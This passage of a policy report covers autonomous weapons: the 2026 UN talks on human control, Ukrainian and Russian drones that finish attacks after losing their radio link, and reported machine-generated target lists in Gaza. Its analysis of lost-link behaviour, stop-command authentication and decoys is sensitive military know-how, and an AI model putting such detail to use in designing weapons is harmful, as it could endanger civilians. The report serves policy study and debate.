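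Under the draft's clause on halting, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that they contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of "and/or", a drone with a 30-minute self-destruct timer would comply even if nobody could contact it after launch. The draft also doesn't define "timely".

### What the compromise removed

The text lost several provisions on its way to consensus. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the July version as a minimum, but regretted that this version no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

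On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The chair left the matter for possible later negotiations.

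Complaints continued at a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria objected that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of some of the guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission among the subjects that needed more work. Delegates had agreed that people must exercise control, but had given up some of the detail needed to check whether they do. The December clauses on limits and deactivation are best read as proposals, not agreed rules.

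Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the words "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Italy described control in the final text as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". Under that description, as under the US directive, setting limits in advance could be enough.

Campaigners had wanted a stronger phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 proposed in 2013 as the core of a future treaty. Proposals differ, but most would require the user to understand the weapon and the place where it will operate, to limit where and how long it operates, and to be able to intervene. The word "meaningful" is supposed to exclude an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed an event alongside the September talks with "the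 Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### The case for a treaty

The ICRC argues that the existing law governing autonomous weapons leaves too much to judgement in a few dangerous situations, where clear prohibitions would work better. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could target people by itself without a significant risk of violations, because the weapon would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Such weapons might also spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

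The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature rests on a different argument, that other objects can switch between military and civilian use. A tank is always a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. If the bus carries soldiers for two hours of a ten-hour working day and civilians for the rest, a weapon that strikes it at a random moment during that day will kill civilians four times out of five. But many armed groups fight from pickup trucks and ordinary houses, and under this limit an army facing them could hardly use autonomous weapons at all. The ICRC would presumably accept that restriction as the purpose of the rule.

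Austria argued that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation, which would undermine the law. The British, Australian and Chinese phrases give this some support. Austria also thought that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle none of the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. By August more than 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

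The best reason for a treaty may be that officials could test whether a weapon complies before it goes to war. They could do this with a rule about design, such as one requiring every weapon to have a stop command or a fixed search area. Article 57 applies to an attack, so a court or an investigator usually assesses compliance after people have died.

### The case against new binding rules

Russia took the most direct position at the September meeting, saying that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It considers human control important for complying with the law but thinks each state should choose the form of that control. Russia also claims that such weapons can reduce the harm that the law of war exists to limit. That may be true of some weapons, but a state that makes the claim could support it by publishing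 error rates.

The United States argued differently. It praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and wanted the group to spend several more years working out how existing rules apply and what states should do to comply. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. It saw more need to explain the law than to add to it. This is a reasonable approach to a technology that changes every few months, although the Pentagon has so far disclosed little about its own practice.

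India called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation, but asked for enough time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. Its argument did not depend on the law being complete. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it may well fear a missed threat more than Austria or Panama does, and it would have to give up more under a treaty.

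Opponents could also object that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can remove a search limit overnight. Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should require states to share source code. A government that obeyed the treaty could not be sure that its enemy did. This weakens the case for a treaty but does not defeat it, since the ban on targeting civilians is also hard to enforce and few governments would abandon it for that reason.

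### The November 2026 decision

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings.

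On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. It används that word because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

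The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only allowed the experts to formulate elements. But a state that objects to binding rules in 2028 will have the same veto as in 2026, and the decision does not require any armed force to change a weapon in the meantime.

Supporters of a treaty could try to avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, and in October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, and India, which wants more deliberation, both oppose moving the subject out of the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines outside the convention after talks within it had produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined that treaty, and five European members withdrew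 in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

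## Drones that lose their radio link in Ukraine

The UN draft text would accept a self-destruct timer in place of a working stop command. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link that would carry that command. Both armies have therefore moved part of the guidance from the pilot to a computer on the drone, so the drone can finish an attack that nobody can call off.

### How jamming removes the pilot

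The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise drowns out the commands, the pilot can neither steer nor abort. If it drowns out the video, he can no longer see whether there is a reason to abort. Hills and buildings can also block these signals when the drone descends behind them.

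Jamming along the front causes thousands of drones to crash, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described attacking what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. He said his crew could not have hit it without the AI guidance.

When an ordinary FPV drone loses its radio link, the attack usually fails. The drone misses the threat and occasionally crashes in the wrong place. Onboard guidance lets the attack continue without the link, so losing the link no longer serves as an unintended safeguard.

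Another way to avoid jamming is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, which *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) mentions as one solution to lost signals. Radio noise does not affect the cable, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact unless the cable snaps. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, but a commander who has both kinds of drone and a target near civilians would have a good legal reason to choose the cable-guided one.

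### A terminal-guidance attack

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight. Engineers can add it to an FPV drone by attaching a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, according to a speaker in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. Its maker, The Fourth Law, flew it without explosives.

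1. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and watched its video.
2. He selected a target, a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road.
3. A red flash on the monitor told him that the software had locked on to the car.
4. He let go of the stick. The onboard computer kept correcting the course as the car moved.
5. The drone flew itself to the car, where in combat it would have exploded.

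The computer takes over for the last 500 metres. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, that takes 20 seconds. *Engines of war*, citing CSIS, gives takeover distances of 2 km or more, which at the same speed takes at least 80 seconds.

How late the pilot can stop the attack depends on the radio link. If the link holds and the drone still accepts commands after locking on, a pilot who needs 5.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide and send the order can react to anything he sees until the drone is about 140 metres from the target. If the link drops just after the lock, his last chance is at the lock, 500 metres out. The time condition for a halt then fails however quickly he reacts. He cannot know in advance when the link will fail, so he should treat locking on as his final decision.

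A target's behaviour can change a lot in 20 seconds. *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* describes footage of drivers swerving and soldiers jumping aside, shooting or throwing things at the drone. Targeting software has to react to such manoeuvres to work well. But a soldier might also raise his hands in that time, and the law of war protects people who clearly surrender. Software that follows a moving shape will follow him too, unless its designers have trained it to recognise surrender.

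### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best-known figures come from a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* and *Engines of war* both cite its estimate that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar writes that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures are consistent, since a crew with a 12% success rate would need about eight drones per target on average.

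These figures are rough estimates, and differences in jamming, weather, targets and pilots could account for part of the gain. The report describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", which fits only the top of the old range, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

Manufacturers' figures require even more caution. The Bumblebee is a drone from Swift Beat, a company belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* cites a manufacturer's pamphlet for a figure of over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many flights hit their targets. In one attack the feature describes, piloted drones had missed a building. A Bumblebee reached it and exploded against an outside wall, but it was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

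A success rate measures how often the drone reaches the target the pilot selected, whether or not the pilot chose correctly. If pilots choose the wrong target in 2% of attacks, 100 drones with a 15% success rate would produce about 15 hits, of which 0.3 would be on the wrong target. With a 75% success rate, they would produce 75 hits, of which 1.5 would be wrong. The proportion of wrong hits is the same, but there are five times as many because jamming stops fewer drones, including those sent at the wrong target.

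### What a drone should do when the link drops

Designers have to choose the lost-link behaviour before launch, when nobody knows whether the pilot will have picked the right target.

| Behaviour | If the target is wrong | If the target is right |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the dive and come down nearby | The people at the target survive, but the explosive may endanger others | The target escapes and the crew probably lose the drone |
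| Return to the launch area | The crew can check the target before trying again | The target escapes, and an enemy who follows the drone may find the crew |
| Loiter until the link returns | The pilot may see the mistake in time | The target may move away, and the battery may run out |
| Self-destruct in the air | The target survives, but fragments may hit people below | The target escapes, though the enemy cannot recover an intact drone |
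| Continue | The drone hits the wrong target | The drone hits the right target despite the jamming |

Only continuing the attack defeats the jammer, so this behaviour appeals to soldiers who are running out of time and ammunition. It makes sense when a drone is chasing an armoured vehicle that is about to overrun a trench, because the consequences of missing the threat are severe. It is much harder to justify when the drone is diving at a parked lorry in a village, since the crew can usually try again.

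What a drone should do when it loses its link also depends on the stage of the attack. Suppose civilians come near a target at random, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one arrives is about 3% during a 20-second dive, but about 95% during a 30-minute search. A designer might therefore let a drone finish a dive at a target the pilot has already selected, but make it abort if the link drops while it is still searching for one.

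Smoke or trees can break the drone's lock on its target during the dive. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert explains that software can automatically find the target again and continue the attack. If the drone finds the same car, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it finds a similar car, the computer has chosen a new target. The 2012 US directive required designers to prevent this, but the 2023 version no longer explicitly forbids it. A sensible safeguard would be to let the drone search for a few seconds, close to where it last detected the target, and abort if it doesn't find it.

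### Protecting the stop command

A stop command protects people from a mistaken attack, but the enemy can also exploit it. An enemy who can forge the command can disarm every drone that obeys it, and one who records a real command may be able to replay it later. If a drone treats a lost radio link as an order to stop, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link, without imitating the command.

Authentication lets the drone reject forged messages. The pilot's equipment and the drone share a secret key, which the equipment uses to calculate a short code for each message. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy who sent 1,000 guesses a second throughout a 20-minute flight would have about a 0.03% chance of finding the right one. Each message also carries a counter number, and the drone rejects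 any number it has already seen, which prevents an enemy from recording a genuine message and sending it again.

The keys need protection too, since drones regularly fall into enemy hands. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts could read the images and code on an unencrypted computer from a Russian drone. Each drone should have its own key, so that capturing one does not expose the others.

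Designers may reasonably require weaker proof that a command is genuine when it tells a drone to stop than when it orders an attack on something new. A false stop command usually loses a cheap drone and a chance to hit the enemy, whereas a false attack order could kill anyone. False stop commands are more dangerous for interceptor drones defending a city, because an enemy who stopped all of them during a raid could do a great deal of damage.

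A jammer can block a message however well it is authenticated. Time and area limits set before launch avoid this problem because they need no message, and they also serve as a legal precaution. A jammer cannot change the drone's internal clock, but it can disrupt satellite navigation, so a drone with an area limit also needs another way to work out where it is.

### Decoys, camouflage and targets that move

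The enemy can also interfere with what the camera sees. Suppose ten tanks and ten inflatable decoys stand in a wood, and the software identifies 90% of the real tanks and 60% of the decoys as tanks. It will pick out nine tanks and six decoys, so 40% of its attacks will be on decoys. On a test range without decoys, the same software might make hardly any mistakes.

Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes a drone and does little other harm. The danger is greater if the decoy stands beside a house, or if what looks like a tank is a tractor with a farmer in it. Decoys fool pilots as well, but a pilot with a working link can fly round for another look or ask a reconnaissance crew what they see. A drone that has had no link since it locked on to its target has only its camera and whatever checks its programmers provided.

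Movement causes a different kind of error. A lorry that drives behind a building may come out next to a similar one, and the software may follow the wrong lorry. The drone then hits a vehicle the pilot never selected, even though his original choice was correct.

Camouflage mainly causes missed threats, and civilians can use it too. According to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*, people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at different angles around the gas tanks at petrol stations to mislead the cameras of Russian drones. Whether this saves lives depends partly on what a drone does when it cannot find its target. If it is instructed to attack the next best match, the sheeting may only move the explosion a few metres.

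### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with dozens of FPV drones that its agents had reportedly smuggled nearby on trucks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged up to 41 aircraft, and cites damage estimates of $2 billion to $7 billion.

According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. Because operators selected the target groups, the drones were probably semi-autonomous under the US definitions, even if a computer chose which aircraft in a group to hit first.

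Spiderweb is good evidence that drones with this kind of backup guidance can work far behind the front. It is weaker evidence that they can tell military from civilian targets, because bombers parked on a military airfield are large, distinctive and usually at some distance from civilians. It is also impossible to tell from the number of damaged aircraft how many drones finished their attack without a pilot.

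### Did the machine choose the target?

Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed an autonomous loitering munition, the V2U, in February 2025. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U contains a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software, and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. It also contains an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and many Chinese parts. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. The account comes from one side in the war, but a list of parts is fairly easy to check against wreckage. The parts show that the drone could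 carry software for choosing targets, but not that the software chose the target in any particular attack.

Investigators had more evidence about a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that it then chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building instead, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*.

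Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Experts who read the stored code said it showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

The code is the strongest evidence. A drone without an antenna might just be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita points out. The New York Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not mention the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

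Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that machines were now making the decision to strike. Even on the Ukrainian account, this is only partly true, because people chose the petrol station and taught the software to look for propane tanks. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one station are a "specific target group" under the US directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Under either classification, the people who sent the drone would still have to explain why a petrol station in a city was a lawful target, even if the computer chose between the tanks and the pumps.

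The same gap in the evidence explains the older dispute about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. The UN report described attacks in 2020 without a data connection to an operator, while the manufacturer, STM, says an operator is meant to carry out the strikes.

The two accounts can both be true. If an operator selects a target and the link then drops, the drone attacks without a data connection even though a person chose the target. To prove that a drone chose its own target, investigators would need the software, the mission settings or a recording of an attack in which it did so. No one has proven that a Kargu-2 selected anyone in Libya by itself, or that such an attack killed anyone.

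### Practice and rules in late 2026

Most drones at the front still attack targets that a person has chosen. Meduza notes that until the Zaporizhzhia strike, both sides' only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock on to targets an operator had already picked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems do not usually find, select and engage targets on their own. Ukraine's association of arms makers says in RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* that in most combat systems a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire.

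Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 only a small share of Ukraine's drones had it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reported that by August 2026 over 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with AI, and that the defence ministry wanted machine vision on every drone at the front. These figures cover guidance and recognition software, and give little indication of how often a computer picks the target.

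Some Ukrainian drones have also reportedly chosen their own targets. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts a claim by drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator and orders, in effect, to kill "everything it sees". He says the drones sent back no video, so operators flew others to the area afterwards and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only public evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. If the account is accurate, nobody could have called the drones back, so the attack was lawful only if commanders had good reason to believe that no civilians were in the area.

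More recently, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in test strikes in occupied Crimea. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the drone was not in mass production. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests.

Such tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's rules. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The ministry may have made an exception for experiments, or may consider it sufficient that a person chooses the search area. In either case, somebody must have authorised the strikes in Crimea, and a published rule would make it clearer who did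 and who would answer for a mistake.

Russia does not appear to have published any rule that requires a person to verify each target. At the UN, it supports human control but wants each state to choose the form. In Life.ru's *Автономные дроны против цифровых штабов*, Andrei Pinchuk, a commentator and former security minister of the Russian-backed separatist authorities in Donetsk, says Russian developers are concentrating on drones that recognise targets and continue their missions despite jamming. He does not indicate what Russian crews are allowed to do with these drones.

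Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because human control can take minutes or even days. His argument is strong for an interceptor chasing a fast drone, but weaker for his own company's weapon, because its pilot selects the target in seconds and still gets most of the benefit of automatic guidance.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. This is a fair criticism of systems that propose targets for a person to approve. It applies less to a drone pilot who finds the target on video himself, although he too will have less reason to look carefully if the software puts a box around every vehicle before he has identified it.

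## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, software reportedly proposed targets and Israeli officers approved them, sometimes within seconds, whereas Ukrainian drone pilots usually choose a target themselves before software takes over. The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostage. Journalists have since described two Israeli programs, Lavender, which they say proposed people as targets, and the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which they say proposed buildings. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge both tools but reject most of what the journalists' sources say about them.

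### How Lavender reportedly scores people

The most detailed account is an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reposted by Transcend Media Service as *‘Lavender’* (2024). It relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with these tools. Fortune (2024) cautioned that it could not verify their claims.

According to the officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone with a high enough score became a potential target. Three people familiar with the systems gave The Washington Post a similar description, according to The Jerusalem Post. They said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group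 with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Many harmless people fit such a profile, especially in a war, when families move house and share phones. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One source who worked with the data science team said the training data had included rescue workers under the label "Hamas operative". If so, Lavender had been trained to mark rescue workers, and more data with the same labels would not have corrected this.

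The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people.

### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically, which made it possible to strike the homes of junior Hamas members on a very large scale.

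People still decided what kinds of buildings to attack. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Several sources said such strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Better software would not resolve this disagreement, which is about the choice to attack that category of target.

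A Guardian report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which is 730 times as many. It also quotes the IDF's website as saying that the Gospel helped to "produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now describes the tool more modestly, saying that it combines data from separate sources and suggests which physical objects an analyst should examine (IDF, 2024; last updated on 19 October 2026).

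Sylvia (2025) describes both programs as aids for building target profiles, which people analyse before a possible strike. The Washington Post's sources said that estimates from several algorithms fed into the Gospel. A wrong score for a person could therefore cast suspicion on his building, and an analyst who saw both the score and the suspicion about the building might mistake them for independent evidence.

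### From a name to a strike

The two sides disagree about almost every step after Lavender marks a person. The IDF's position below comes from its 2026 text and a statement The Guardian printed in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| Step | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | A list of suspected militants to attack | A database that cross-references existing intelligence and cannot be the sole basis for a target |
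| Human review | About 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target is male | An independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an authorised intelligence officer |
| Expected civilian deaths | A preset allowance of up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |
| Weapon | Unguided bombs for junior militants | A suitable munition for each target, with precision-guided weapons in the clear majority of strikes |
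| Permission | Followed once the target passed the first check and the limit on civilian deaths | A decision by an operational commander |

According to the officers, another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked person entered his family home, and they attacked people there because that was where they were easiest to find. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he and his family had moved elsewhere, and two other families were in the building. Seven hours was ample time to check again, so a lack of time does not explain the failure.

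Software also reportedly estimated civilian deaths, by taking the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Nobody watched the house to check, and one source recalled bombing a building in which several families were hiding together.

Some independent evidence supports this part of the account. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 the organisation found what looked like operational data in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website. The data appeared to come from systems for tracking residents' movements and projecting civilian harm in particular areas. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the IDF's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. The discovery makes it more likely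 that area-based estimates existed, but it does not show how officers used them in any particular strike.

The officers said the army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. That removed the *assess* step from the kill chain, so nobody could tell whether the 10% error rate from the early sample still held, and nobody had new evidence for suspending the use of the lists.

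### How far the two accounts conflict

The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, not what the officers say they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or commanders relaxed them in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets.

The accounts contradict each other on two points. The IDF says it never assesses civilian harm by category, which would rule out a fixed allowance of civilian harm in strikes on junior militants. In April 2024 it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

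The second denial is hard to reconcile with a recording of a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence centre for data science and AI, identified only as "Col. Yoav", described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture and the Washington Post's sources make it fairly likely that the IDF scored people in some way. The evidence for the 20-second reviews and the preset allowances comes mainly from the officers' accounts.

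The officers' accounts also differ. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that general approval to use Lavender came about two weeks into the war and that the list grew later. According to the sources, the practice had ended by April 2024, partly because of American pressure.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the systems improved speed more than accuracy, but notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. If the IDF kept logs, they could settle much of the dispute. Investigators would need to know how long each analyst had a file open, what the analyst consulted, what score the person in the file had, and who last changed the threshold.

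### When a veto no longer checks anything

If the reported figures hold, 10% of 37,000 people, or 3,700, were wrongly marked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A 10% error rate on the list means that one in ten of the people listed was wrongly marked, not one in ten of all residents. Nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were not militants, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that the program wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600.

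One person spending 20 seconds on each name would get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At 30 minutes per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 working days, though 50 analysts could finish in about 46. Reviewing the Gospel's reported 100 buildings a day at the same pace would take seven analysts. A serious review would have slowed the bombing considerably, but a large intelligence service could have done it.

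The usefulness of a review depends on what the reviewer checks, not just how long it takes. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man marked by mistake, even if the analyst spends half an hour on it. Comparing a name with a reliable list of rescue workers might take only ten seconds and would catch some errors. A veto provides no check when the reviewer is just as likely to approve a wrong target as a right one. One officer's statement that he had "zero added value as a human" fits this description.

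An armed force can test whether its reviewers catch errors without knowing which targets are wrong. If 10% of a list is wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of the list, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. At those rates, Lavender's reviewers would have rejected 370 names and left at least 3,330 people wrongly marked. Supervisors could also add 100 files of people they know to be harmless and count how many the reviewers approve.

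Better review would still have prevented only part of the harm. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes from a list that is 90% accurate, and each strike kills the marked person and five civilians. The 100 mistaken strikes kill 600 civilians, including the people wrongly marked, and the 900 correct ones kill 4,500. A perfect list would prevent the 600 deaths, but the other 4,500 would still result from the decision to bomb junior militants at home and from the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept. Whether such strikes are lawful depends on proportionality, which an identification score does not measure.

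### Moving the score threshold

Somebody has to choose the score at which a person goes on the target list. A lower threshold puts more militants on the list, but also more civilians. In the table, the 37,000 people and the 3,700 errors at a threshold of 70 match the reported figures. The other numbers, including the total of 40,000 militants, are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | People marked | Wrongly marked | Militants missed | Share of errors among those added at this step |
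|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 450 | 25,450 | 3% |
| 80 | 27,000 | 1,650 | 14,650 | 10% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 6,700 | about 20% |
| 60 | 52,000 | 12,700 | 700 | 60% |

At a threshold of 70, the list as a whole is 90% accurate, but about one in five of the last 10,000 people added is listed wrongly. An officer who treats every name as 90% certain overestimates the evidence against people near the threshold. Lowering the threshold again, to 60, would add 6,000 militants and 9,000 harmless people to the list. A sample taken at the higher threshold would not reveal this.

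A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more targets. He said that Lavender began to mark rescue workers and police officers when the definition of a Hamas operative became broader.

A shortage of targets is a poor reason to lower the threshold, because it doesn't change how much harm a wrong strike or a missed threat would do. The officers also described junior militants as unimportant. If missing one does little harm, the army should require more certainty before bombing his home, but the officers said these targets were checked the least. By their account, the army treated missing a junior militant as a worse error than a wrong strike, even when it considered him hardly worth a guided bomb.

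Another officer defended the practice by saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every junior target. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This view has some merit, because a grieving analyst may well see guilt everywhere. But people in the same angry atmosphere were choosing the threshold and the civilian allowance, so the machine kept their emotions out of only one part of the process.

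None of the officers named the person who set the threshold. Col. Yoav's "we" suggests that specialists in his centre helped set it. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said such decisions "were not made at high levels". The IDF says the operational commander decides on each strike, so that commander would presumably answer for it. If the officers are right, whoever lowered the threshold by ten points affected thousands of people, and an inquiry into single strikes could easily miss that person.

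### Experiments on automation bias

The behaviour the officers described resembles automation bias, which can persist even when other information contradicts the machine, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The officers were also under orders and pressure, so it is impossible to tell from their behaviour alone how much of the problem was psychological. Experiments can separate these causes better.

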